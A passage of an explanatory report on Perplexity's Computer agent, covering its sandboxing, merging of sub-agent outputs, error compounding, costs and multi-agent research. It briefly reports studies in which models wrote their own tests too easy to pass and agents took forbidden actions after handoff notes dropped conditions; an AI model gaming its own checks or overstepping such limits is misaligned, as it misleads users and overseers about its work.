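Portable Computer moves the models, the harness and the sandbox onto the user's machine. At launch it ran on Linux machines with an Nvidia graphics card that had at least 24 GB of memory, and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. Nuñez says work that stays on the device uses no credits.

A smaller model needs a simpler harness. Qwen 3.8 27B, the main model at launch, has a context window of about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that its performance begins to suffer beyond 100,000. The company therefore uses short standing instructions, a small set of core tools, and skills that load only when a task needs them. It also replaced some connectors with compact command-line tools, because the usual MCP versions use many tokens. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* that the software also uses compaction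 to keep prompts below 100,000 tokens.

The sandbox uses the machine's own operating system to restrict what the agent can access. It blocks unauthorised network connections and keeps the model out of parts of the system that its work doesn't involve. If the sandbox isn't available, the harness shuts down rather than run tools without protection. This is stricter than the usual practice in open-source harnesses, which run commands with all of the user's permissions. But restrictions within one operating system depend on its kernel, so they generally isolate code less strongly than a microVM does.

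The results of local processing can still leave the device. In a demonstration for reporters, the agent analysed a start-up's user data on the device and then posted the analysis to Slack, so the conclusions went to Slack's servers even though the raw data could stay on the machine. Deutscher reports that Portable Computer asks for permission before it sends data to outside tools and doesn't give those tools access to files on the device.

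#### Hybrid Compute

Hybrid Compute is a mode that keeps confidential work on the user's Mac. It can move the confidential parts of a cloud task to the Mac without restarting the task. For example, a law firm might have a cloud model research recent court decisions while the Mac summarises a client's private documents. The mode requires a Mac with an Apple chip and macOS 15 or later.

Hybrid Compute is meant to automatically recognise sensitive material such as legal briefs, customer records and patient data, according to ClawBeat's *Perplexity's hybrid agent is a win for AI privacy* (2026). Companies can set their own rules for what counts as sensitive and monitor what goes to the cloud. A user can also start a task on an iPhone and have a connected Mac do the private part.

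Privacy depends on that sorting step. If a cloud model had to read a document to decide whether it was confidential, the document would already have left the Mac, so the check has to happen on the device or use information such as the file's type or location. Missing a confidential document sends private data to the cloud, while wrongly marking one as confidential gives the work to a weaker model than necessary.

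The answer sent back to the cloud can also reveal private information. Suppose the local model reads 40 patient records on the Mac and the cloud model needs a summary for a report. A count of patients by age group may be harmless, but "the patient from Geneva with the rare blood disease" could identify someone without a name. Keeping the records on the Mac doesn't prevent this, so the local model also has to leave identifying details out of its answer.

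## How are the separate outputs merged into one deliverable?

Reporters who covered Computer's launch wrote less about merging than about any other step. AINews' *Perplexity Launches Perplexity Computer, a Multi-Model AI System That Automates Complex Workflows* mentions merging only briefly, saying that sub-agents do the work and the system can "assemble results into a final output". SitePoint's *Introducing Perplexity Computer* notes that Perplexity hasn't disclosed whether subtasks share a scratchpad, keep separate context windows or use some other design.

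### The shared workspace

*Perplexity Computer*, a teardown by Ajit Singh, gives the most detailed account. According to the teardown, each sub-agent saves its results as files in a shared workspace, and the orchestrator builds the final product from those files. Like much of the teardown, this account comes from Singh, not Perplexity. Computer's current sandbox, SPACE, keeps a job's files between steps, which is consistent with the account but doesn't confirm it.

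The main alternative to using files is for each sub-agent to send its result as a message, which goes into the orchestrator's prompt. If ten sub-agents each write 10,000 tokens, their messages add 100,000 tokens to the prompt, and that text stays there through every later step. Shorter messages avoid this, but the orchestrator can't recover details they leave out. With files, each sub-agent can send a 100-token note that names its file. The ten notes add only 1,000 tokens, and the orchestrator can still read the full text if it needs to.

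Long results can still be cut off when they are saved to files, despite the teardown's claim that files remove this risk. To summarise a file, the orchestrator has to read it, and the text then takes up space in the same context window. Files save space when the orchestrator needs only part of the text, or when a program does the merging. For example, a short script can join ten price tables into one spreadsheet without the model reading the rows.

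Files also make mistakes easier to trace. If a slide shows the wrong price, an engineer can open the sub-agent's file and see whether the research or the merge introduced the error. This works only if nothing has overwritten the file. If two sub-agents both save `prices.csv` in the same folder, one table may replace the other. The teardown recommends that developers who want to copy the design use a separate folder for each task and a separate file for each agent.

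### Placing, summarising and resolving

The easiest way to merge outputs is to place finished parts together. If one sub-agent writes a report and another makes an image for it, the orchestrator has to put the image in the right place, at a readable size, with a matching caption. Tech Jack Solutions' guide *Perplexity Computer* describes a larger case, in which Zapier's reviewers asked for a meditation app. Computer worked on the design, code and audio in parallel and had a working web app online in about eight minutes. Because the audio was still a separate part of the app, the reviewers could judge it by listening, and they found it "not ready for prime-time".

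Summarising is harder because the orchestrator has to decide what to leave out. It may also have to find patterns that don't appear in any single sub-agent's output. If three of ten competitors cut their prices in the same month, each output includes at most one of those cuts, so the trend is visible only when the outputs are combined. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures in multi-agent systems, notes that agents often fail to combine information even after exchanging messages successfully.

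Sometimes two sub-agents report different figures, such as $49 and $59 for a rival's price. Both may be right if $49 is the monthly price with annual billing and $59 is the price without it. If the figures conflict, the orchestrator can open both sources, prefer the rival's current price page to an old review, or start another sub-agent to check. If the conflict remains, the report should give both figures.

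Averaging the prices would produce $54, which nobody charges. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a forecasting experiment, where agents anchored on a midpoint when they had to reach a consensus. The teardown reports that Computer compares full web pages to find disagreements between sources, but doesn't explain how Computer settles them.

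Letting the sub-agents debate may not help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of each group. But the agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates, compared with 20 percent of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent, compared with 8 percent.

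Access to evidence made the largest difference. On two tests that require facts from several documents, letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Many of these models were much smaller than the ones Computer uses, so its failure rates are probably different. Still, the experiment suggests that reopening the price page is more useful than debating it.

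### What a merge has to preserve

A number can be correct in a sub-agent's file and misleading in the finished product. Suppose three sub-agents save these prices for competing software:

| Competitor | Price in the sub-agent's file | Price per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| A | $49 per user per month | $49 |
| B | $480 per user per year | $40 |
| C | $150 per month for up to five users | $30 |

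If the merge keeps only 49, 480 and 150, A looks like the cheapest product even though it is the most expensive. The last column also depends on the assumption that the buyer has five users. A team of two would pay $75 each for C, making it the most expensive. The merge therefore has to keep the assumption as well as the units.

Each figure also needs a link to its source so readers can check it. Links and details easily disappear when one model summarises another model's summary. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that small errors can build up as messages pass along a chain, and that models may invent missing details.

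The finished product needs a consistent style too, even if several models wrote its parts. One model can rewrite everything to achieve this, but the rewrite can weaken a warning. A sub-agent might write "do not use this price, because the page dates from 2023", and the rewriting model might change this to "prices may have changed".

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss in simulated office tasks. A reviewing agent identified a condition for an action, such as security approval before sending a document outside the company. Another agent received this finding in a handoff note and chose an action without seeing the full policy.

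When the note included the condition in full, the acting agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 percent of the notes had lost or weakened the condition, and the agent took a forbidden action in 31.9 percent of cases. In another comparison, light summarising weakened the condition in a quarter of the notes but led to no forbidden actions, so a good final result does not prove that the handoff preserved the condition.

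The experiment was designed to stress-test conditions, and its standard instructions told the acting agent not to let a mere caveat stop it, so the percentages don't estimate how often a product like Computer would fail. The repair is more widely useful. Restoring four facts to damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. Those facts were that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime.

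Engineers can prevent some of these losses with a structured handoff, in which every sub-agent fills in the same fields, such as price, currency, billing period, source and date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this because software can check whether a field is missing. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a similar check on combined outputs before other agents can use them. Such a check would catch a missing currency but probably not a wrong one. Perplexity hasn't said whether Computer uses structured handoffs.

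Field names also have to stay the same. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. In one setup, an orchestrator gave written instructions to a coding sub-agent. About 10 percent of builds lost the exact names of input or output fields, although the strongest models avoided the problem. If a merging script looks for a column named `price_usd` but the column is named `cost` in the file, the script may stop or leave the column blank.

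A weak section of a report can be harder to notice than the poor audio in the meditation app, because good prose can hide it. If nine sub-agents find company accounts, the tenth finds only a forum post, and one model writes all ten sections in the same confident tone, the reader can't tell which section relies on the forum post. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting experiment in which later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

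### How errors add up

Suppose a job has ten subtasks that must all be right, and each is right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent

If a check catches and corrects half the errors, each subtask is right 97.5 percent of the time, and the chance that the whole job is right rises to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78 percent. The table extends the calculation to other jobs and a better check.

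| Subtasks | No check | Half the errors corrected | 90% of the errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 90% |

If a checker corrects half the errors, a job can have twice as many subtasks and still have a 60 percent chance of success. But if the checker also spoils 2 percent of the correct results, the ten-part job succeeds about 64 percent of the time, only slightly more often than with no check. The merge can also introduce errors, and if it is right 95 percent of the time, the unchecked job's chance of success drops from 60 to 57 percent.

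These figures are based on the assumption that one error ruins the job. That is too strict for a list of ten restaurants, where nine good entries are still useful, but reasonable for a financial model in which every part feeds into one total.

They also assume that errors are independent. If all ten sub-agents use the same exchange rate, they will tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all ten are right then rises above 60 percent, up to 95 percent if they always succeed or fail together. But if the shared rate is wrong, all ten parts will be wrong.

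### When the checker makes the same mistake

Shared errors are more harmful between a sub-agent and its checker, because the checker then approves the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

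Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Suppose a checker shares 40 percent of the sub-agents' errors and catches half of the rest. It catches only 30 percent of all errors, and the ten-part job succeeds 70 percent of the time instead of 78.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Between human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

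But some pairs are much better than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. In four example pairs, the rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent. Perplexity would have to test particular pairs to know which models can usefully check each other.

The choice of model matters less when a check uses new evidence. A program that adds up a column won't repeat a model's arithmetic mistakes, and opening the cited page can expose an invented price that a second model failed to flag.

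### Checks that are missing or too easy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 types in three groups. Buteau reports in *Multi-Agent Systems Fail Like Organizations* that 44.2 percent of the failures were problems with the system's design and 32.3 percent were misalignment between agents. That leaves 23.5 percent for the third group, failures of verification.

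*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that, in the same study, systems with explicit verifiers failed less often, and a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6 percent. Such a check is especially useful after a merge, because the combined result can be wrong even when every part is correct. For example, five accurate price lists don't make a fair comparison if three cover business plans and two cover consumer plans.

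Finding an error is useful only if someone acts on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "delegation without integration" and "detection without consequence" as failures, and finds counterparts for both in systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. For example, a sub-agent's research might never make it into a slide deck, or a checker might flag an outdated price and the deck might still go out unchanged.

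An orchestrator that writes its own tests may make them too easy. In *AppSci-Bench*, models reached a near-perfect score on their own tests in 65 percent of builds, while doing much worse on tests they hadn't seen. Srivastava and colleagues found that as Claude Opus 4.8 revised its work, its score on its own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, but its score on the unseen tests by only 3.2. Max subscribers could choose Opus 4.8 as Computer's orchestrator. Perplexity hasn't said whether a separate model checks Computer's merged output.

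### Model Council

Model Council, another Perplexity feature that combines the work of several models, launched on 5 February 2026. It sends the same question to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to AlgeriaTech, a synthesizer then shows where the answers agree and differ and writes a combined answer. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* adds that users can open each model's full response. At launch, the feature was available only to Max subscribers on the web.

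Computer divides a job among sub-agents, so if one fails, the deliverable has a gap. Model Council gives three models the same question, so if one fails, the other two have still answered it. Suppose three models are each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. If they do three different parts of a job, all three parts are right 86 percent of the time. If they answer the same question, at least two are right 99 percent of the time.

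That reliability requires generating three answers to one question, and the benefit shrinks when the models share errors. If they always made the same mistakes, all three would be right 95 percent of the time, no better than one. The synthesizer can also misreport a correct majority. AI CERTs, a certification company, raises both concerns, warning that a single synthesizer determines how the answers are presented and that the models may agree only because they share the same misinformation. Users can catch a bad synthesis by opening the full responses, but this won't reveal a mistake that all three models made.

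Baytech Consulting's *Meet Your New Digital Workforce* says Model Council merges the outputs of Computer's sub-agents. It is weak evidence because it also repeats the mistaken claim that Computer uses Moonshot's PARL training method. Tech Jack Solutions describes Model Council as a related feature that runs one prompt through several models. Computer could in principle do both, dividing up a job and then asking several models about one disputed fact. For the $49 and $59 prices, though, checking the seller's website would be cheaper and more reliable.

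## How well does Computer work in practice, and what does it cost?

Perplexity has published two sets of figures for the time Computer saves, one from its own staff and one from a study with a Harvard researcher. Outside evidence comes mainly from reviewers who each gave Computer a few jobs.

### The claim of 3.25 years of work in four weeks

When Perplexity opened Computer to business customers in March, it said the product had saved its internal teams $1.6 million in labour costs and done 3.25 years of work in four weeks. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks* reports that these figures came from internal testing of more than 16,000 queries, measured against benchmarks used by organisations such as McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group. Perplexity named these institutions but not the benchmarks, and the comparison doesn't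 mean that any of them took part in the study.

Companies usually build such a figure from two multiplications:

hours saved = number of queries × hours a person would need for each

money saved = hours saved × value of an hour

A benchmark supplies the hours, such as an estimate that an analyst needs three hours to write a company profile. Perplexity hasn't published its estimates, but the totals give the averages. These depend on what it means by a year of work:

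| Meaning of a year | Hours in 3.25 years | Human time per query | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working year of 2,000 hours | 6,500 | 24 minutes | $246 |
| A calendar year, day and night | 28,470 | 107 minutes | $56 |

An average of $246 an hour is very high for ordinary staff, so the second reading fits the dollar figure better.

The announcement doesn't mention the time staff spent writing requests and checking results, or the work they threw away. If a quarter of the results were unusable and each query took ten minutes of staff time, the saving would be about $540,000 on the first reading and $1.05 million on the second.

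Perplexity doesn't describe a comparison group either. A fair test would compare teams using Computer with similar teams doing similar work with their usual tools. Without that comparison, the calculation treats every query as a job that somebody would have done by hand, when some of those jobs weren't worth a person's time.

The reduction in waiting time can also overstate how much labour Computer saves. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's head of business, told VentureBeat (2026) about asking Computer what share of its users had bought extra credits. The analysis arrived within a minute. A data scientist would probably have taken a few hours to respond, but would have spent most of that time on other things, so the company saved much less than a few hours of labour.

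### The same request in two products

A better-designed study from June, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), compared Computer with Perplexity's search engine, using records from Computer's first three months. People tend to send easy questions to a search engine and hard jobs to an agent, so comparing all sessions would be misleading. The study used 10,000 cases in which the same person had sent both products a nearly identical opening request.

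Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search engine. Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cut the time needed for a task by 87 percent, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94 percent.

These are estimates because the study didn't time people doing the tasks. Yang, in a newsletter post also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, explains the main method:

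1. Sort Computer's tool calls into research, which the search engine could also do, and other actions, which a person would have to do by hand.
2. Estimate how long an experienced person would take over each of those other actions, and add up the times.
3. For Computer, allow ten minutes for a person to give instructions and check the work. Added to the 26 minutes of machine time, this gives 36.
4. Convert the human time into money, using average American wages in each field.

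The second step can overstate the savings when Computer works inefficiently. If Computer needs five attempts to write a working script, the method may count five attempts for a person as well. But Yang and colleagues also had a language model estimate the human time from the request alone, which avoids this problem, and the results were similar. In interviews, 25 users reported even larger savings.

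The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the ten minutes of oversight, because Computer would keep its average cost advantage until oversight took about 260 minutes per task. So the study is fairly good evidence that Computer saves time on these tasks, if the results are good enough to use.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The study counted users as dissatisfied if their next message suggested it, such as a correction or a repeated request. By this measure, users were dissatisfied with 1.3 percent of queries on Computer and 2.9 percent on the search engine. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed report counts as satisfied. It also notes that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the study included no rival products. The results therefore can't show whether Computer is better than an agent such as Claude Cowork.

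In the study, Computer paused at least once in 38 percent of sessions, most often to get approval or ask a question. Users stopped it in only 3.7 percent of sessions, about the same rate as for the search engine. Yang takes the low rate as a sign of trust, but people who leave a job running in the background may not be there to stop it.

Independent research on other agents supports the finding on speed but not on quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents worked 88.3 to 96.6 percent faster than people and cost 90.4 to 96.2 percent less, close to Perplexity's figures. However, the agents' work was worse, partly because they made things up and misused tools. According to PPC Land, the study compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, and automating work with AI slowed people down by 17.7 percent once the researchers included the time spent checking it.

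### What reviewers found

Zapier's reviewers disliked the audio in their meditation app and found Computer's web navigation brittle. Moore preferred Computer's orchestration to its web development.

A reviewer for the personal blog mejba.me asked Computer for an interactive dashboard comparing ten speech-to-text companies. It produced a working web page with company profiles, price tables and an analysis of user reviews that included specific complaints. The reviewer thought the page was good enough for a strategy meeting, though not at the level of Tableau, a professional charting program. A polished dashboard can still contain a wrong price, so someone would need to check the figures before the meeting.

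Karo has the longest experience of any reviewer here. On launch night, Karo made two small apps, four packets of research and an automation. After nine months of almost daily use, Karo gave Computer these scores in November:

| Category | Score out of 10 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished product | 9 | Parallel sub-agents, cited sources and real files |
| Small apps and dashboards | 7 | Fast first versions, but putting them online can take costly repeated attempts |
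| Automation and recurring work | 7 | It works, but someone has to check the runs |
| Privacy and security | 7 | Local mode and an open-source sandbox, but Perplexity keeps consumers' data by default |
| Predictable cost | 5 | Previews and spending caps help, but the cost per task still varies widely |
| Overall | 7.5 | Worth it for research-heavy work that the user reviews |

These are one person's judgements, but they agree with the other reviews. Computer does best at collecting and arranging information, and less well at building things that have to keep working, such as apps. Karo recommends it to analysts, writers and people running a business alone, but not to programmers who need a fixed price per task.

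Posts from launch week were more enthusiastic. According to one widely shared analysis, which Perplexity promoted on its official accounts, Computer had replaced $225,000 a year of marketing software in a weekend. Other users built financial dashboards that looked like the Bloomberg Terminal, an expensive data service for traders. Shevelenko told VentureBeat that "you cannot one-shot Bloomberg" and that the Terminal has many features Computer can't rebuild. VentureBeat also reports that Perplexity cancelled a press demonstration of Computer after engineers found problems a few hours beforehand.

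There seems to be no public, independent benchmark of Computer as a whole. Perplexity's WANDR and the *OpenSaC* experiment test search methods, and search is only part of what Computer does. A benchmark of the full product would need to record the date, the orchestrator and the effort level, because the same request can now run in many ways. An early result would soon have gone out of date as Perplexity changed orchestrators.

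### Credits and plans

Computer charges in credits, and 100 credits cost $1. The table combines the plan prices with the allowances listed on Perplexity's help page in September. The enterprise prices come from Perplexity's *Enterprise Pricing and Billing*.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | None | 4,000 |
| Max | $200 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
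| Enterprise Pro | $40 per user | 500 | None listed |
| Enterprise Max | $325 per user | 15,000 | None listed |

Perplexity has changed these terms often. The bonus for Max was 20,000 credits at launch, and by June the plans had changed twice that year, according to Karo (2026). The Pro row went out of date on 9 November, when Perplexity began including some weekly Computer use for paying Pro subscribers. Some US users without a paid plan can also try Computer for a limited number of turns, according to Releasebot.

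The credits included in Max are worth $100 at the list price, half the cost of the subscription. A Pro subscriber who bought 10,000 credits would pay $120, which is $80 less than a Max subscriber pays for the same number. Max is therefore worth its price mainly to people who want its other benefits, such as extra models and Teammates, or who can use the bonus. The bonus is worth $350 at the list price but expires after 30 days.

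Unused monthly credits don't carry over. Purchased credits expire after the user goes a year without using Computer. Perplexity's help page is inconsistent about what happens to purchased credits after a cancellation, saying in one place that they remain for up to a year and in another that the user loses them.

When a user runs out of credits, Computer saves the work and pauses the task until there are more. Users can turn on automatic refills, which are off by default, and set a monthly limit for them. Every Max account has a cap on credit charges, which starts at $200 a month and can go up to $5,000. Businesses can share a pool of credits among their staff and set limits for each person or team.

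Perplexity restores a user's credits if a task fails because of an error on the company's side, such as a sandbox crash. Users generally don't get a refund if the result is disappointing, the task costs more than expected, or they stop it partway through.

Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*, reports that in September Perplexity also began charging Computer credits for the browser-control feature in Comet, and that Pro subscribers complained. They had no monthly credits at the time, so they had to pay extra for the feature once their bonus credits ran out.

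### What a month's allowance buys

Perplexity gives typical ranges for four sizes of task. The last column shows how many would fit into the monthly allowance on Max:

| Task | Credits | Price | Number per 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as summarising an earnings call | 100–350 | $1.00–$3.50 | 28–100 |
| Complex, such as a report comparing competitors | 350–950 | $3.50–$9.50 | 10–28 |
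| Heavy, such as a pitch deck with financial figures | 875–2,275 | $8.75–$22.75 | 4–11 |
| Mega, such as a video or a large data project | 2,400–9,800 | $24–$98 | 1–4 |

The same help page lists light tasks at about 15 to 70 credits, which doesn't match the first row. Both ranges may be right for different jobs. Karo spent 31 credits on ALT text, a short written description of an image for people who can't see it. The dashboard on ten speech-to-text companies cost 400 to 500 credits, which fits the range for complex tasks.

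Suppose a Max subscriber wants the following in one month:

- 12 dashboards at 450 credits each: 5,400 credits
- 40 image descriptions at 31 credits each: 1,240 credits
- 2 pitch decks at 1,575 credits each, the middle of Perplexity's range: 3,150 credits

The total is 9,790 credits, just within the allowance. But if three of the dashboards come out badly and the user runs them again, the total rises to 11,140, and the 1,140 credits over the allowance cost $11.40. Even without repeats, two pitch decks at the top of the range would bring the total to 11,190. This is why users find it hard to budget for Computer, even when they know what work they need.

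Shevelenko estimated that a text briefing costs Perplexity about 15 cents in computing power, but customers pay at least $1 for a research task in the table. Even $10 would be cheap if the briefing saved a chief of staff five hours, as Shevelenko said.

### Why delegation uses more tokens

Dividing a job among sub-agents adds to its cost because several models have to read the same material. Each sub-agent needs its own instructions and background, and the orchestrator then has to read what the sub-agents found.

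Perplexity hasn't published a token count for a typical job, so this example of a report on five competitors uses illustrative numbers. Each agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up 8,000 tokens, a general market report takes up 10,000, and the web pages about each competitor take up 20,000. The orchestrator writes each sub-agent a 500-token prompt, and each sub-agent returns 2,000 tokens of findings.

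| Text | One agent | Orchestrator and five sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | 8,000 | 48,000 |
| Prompts for sub-agents, written and read | 0 | 5,000 |
| Market report | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Web pages about competitors | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Findings, written and read | 0 | 20,000 |
| Final report | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **123,000** | **228,000** |

The team uses 85 percent more tokens than the single agent, although both read the same web pages. Most of the increase comes from the instructions and the market report, which the single agent reads only once. The orchestrator could reduce this increase by sending each sub-agent only the relevant page of the market report, at the risk of leaving out something important.

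This count leaves out the text that an agent resends at every step of its loop. If the single agent reads about one competitor at a time, its prompt grows to 118,000 tokens, and it resends 280,000 tokens in total. The sub-agents have short conversations, so the whole team resends only 53,000.

If every token were charged at full price, the team would therefore be cheaper, using 281,000 tokens to the single agent's 403,000. With prompt caching, the single agent is cheaper. At GLM 5.2's rates, a cached token costs less than a fifth as much as a new one, so the single agent's work would cost as much as about 175,000 new tokens and the team's as much as about 238,000, or 36 percent more. This estimate prices the tokens that models write the same as those they read, although written tokens usually cost more.

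The choice of models can change the result again. In this example, the sub-agents account for 88 percent of the team's cost. Running them on a model at half the price would cut the team's total to the equivalent of about 133,000 tokens, less than the single agent's. A cheaper orchestrator, such as Perplexity's retrained GLM model, would save much less here because the orchestrator does little of the reading.

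Long conversations cost more even without sub-agents. In November, Perplexity began compacting long conversations in the background, which it says reduced the credits used per turn by 7 percent. Users can also keep the history short by starting a new conversation for an unrelated job.

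## Does a team of models do better than one model?

Perplexity's case for Computer is that a job goes better when several agents share it, and that those agents should run on different companies' models. These two claims need separate evidence because a system can follow one without the other. For example, ten sub-agents can all run on Claude Opus 4.6, and a single agent can use Gemini for one request and Claude for the next.

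### Separating the two claims

A fair test would compare four systems on the same jobs:

| System | Who does the job | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent | The best single model |
| B | An orchestrator and sub-agents | The same model for all of them |
| C | One agent | The best model for each job |
| D | An orchestrator and sub-agents | The best model for each subtask |

Computer is a version of D. The difference between A and B is the effect of dividing the work, and the difference between B and D is the effect of mixing models within a team. Together they make up Computer's whole advantage over a single agent:

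D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

Suppose A completes 70 percent of the jobs, B completes 78 percent and D completes 80 percent. The team of different models beats the single agent by ten points, but eight of those points come from dividing the work. A company with only its own models, such as Anthropic, could offer the same eight-point gain by dividing work among them.

All four systems need the same tools, because a comparison between a well-equipped team and a poorly equipped single agent would mostly measure the difference in tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 office tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for business records. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that had a fixed set of narrow tools completed 32.9 percent of the tasks, while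 an agent with a command line completed 72.7 percent. The tools alone accounted for that 40-point gap. Among the four leading models that used the command line, the best and worst were only six points apart.

A fair comparison also requires giving both systems the same token budget. A team that uses ten times as many tokens may do better because it did more work, and a single agent with that budget could try the job several times and keep the best result.

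### A planner and an executor

The same researchers compared A with B by splitting the job between two agents. A planner explored the platform and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. Both agents used the same model and tools, so the experiment tests the effect of dividing the work, not of combining different models.

| System | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
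|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Sonnet 4.6, planner and executor | 71.5% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.8% | $0.80 |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Opus 4.6, planner and executor | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 78.8% | $1.41 |

With Sonnet, the second agent raised the overall score by 2.1 points. Each overall score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the gain. Over 100 tasks, the pair would complete about two more tasks than the single agent and cost $24 more, or roughly $11 for each extra success. Replacing Sonnet with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the single agent raised the score by 4.8 points and cut the cost to $0.09 per task.

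The planner helped most on ERPNext, where many tasks involve creating several linked records. It looked up what the database fields meant before the executor changed anything. In one case, a field's label contradicted its internal name, and an agent that explored and acted at the same time could easily have missed this.

With Opus, the overall gain disappeared. Bechard and colleagues suggest that a stronger model does this planning by itself. Opus 4.6 was Computer's orchestrator at launch, so the result is relevant, but it covers only part of what Computer does. Most of the tasks were short and involved a single platform. The planner and executor also worked one after the other, so the experiment didn't test parallel sub-agents.

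### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest test of dividing work among agents. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent and the teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than the single agent.

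In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software simply joined their outputs. In another, they debated until they agreed. A third had an orchestrator, and the last had an orchestrator and also let the agents talk to one another. The design with only an orchestrator is closest to Computer.

| Test | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: analysing companies | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
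| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench: common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft: making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Across all six tests and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent, but that average includes one large gain and one large loss.

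The finance questions are easy to divide. One agent can study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. A single agent working through the same sources one after another often didn't search widely enough.

Making an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third did necessary work, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up computation that a single agent could use for the task.

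Perplexity's example of comparing five competitors resembles the finance test, since the research on one company rarely depends on the research on another. The trip to Japan mixes independent and dependent tasks, but an orchestrator could give the whole chain of route, hotels and reservations to one sub-agent, which would have all the relevant details in one conversation. Karo scored research higher than building apps, which also fits the pattern.

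#### How strong is the 45 percent rule?

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but coordination still takes effort. The rule matched the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the two programming tests.

The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker than this suggests. It comes from only six tests, and results from the same test tend to be similar. When the researchers accounted for that similarity, the term for the rule in their statistical model was no longer statistically significant. Terminal-Bench, in the table, is also an exception to the rule, because the single agent scored only 34.4 percent and the team with an orchestrator still did worse.

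The general idea fits the planner experiment, where Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7 percent of the time alone and gained nothing from a partner. Newer models will succeed more than 45 percent of the time on more of today's tasks, but their users will also give them harder ones. So the rule doesn't mean teams will stop being useful as models improve.

#### Larger teams

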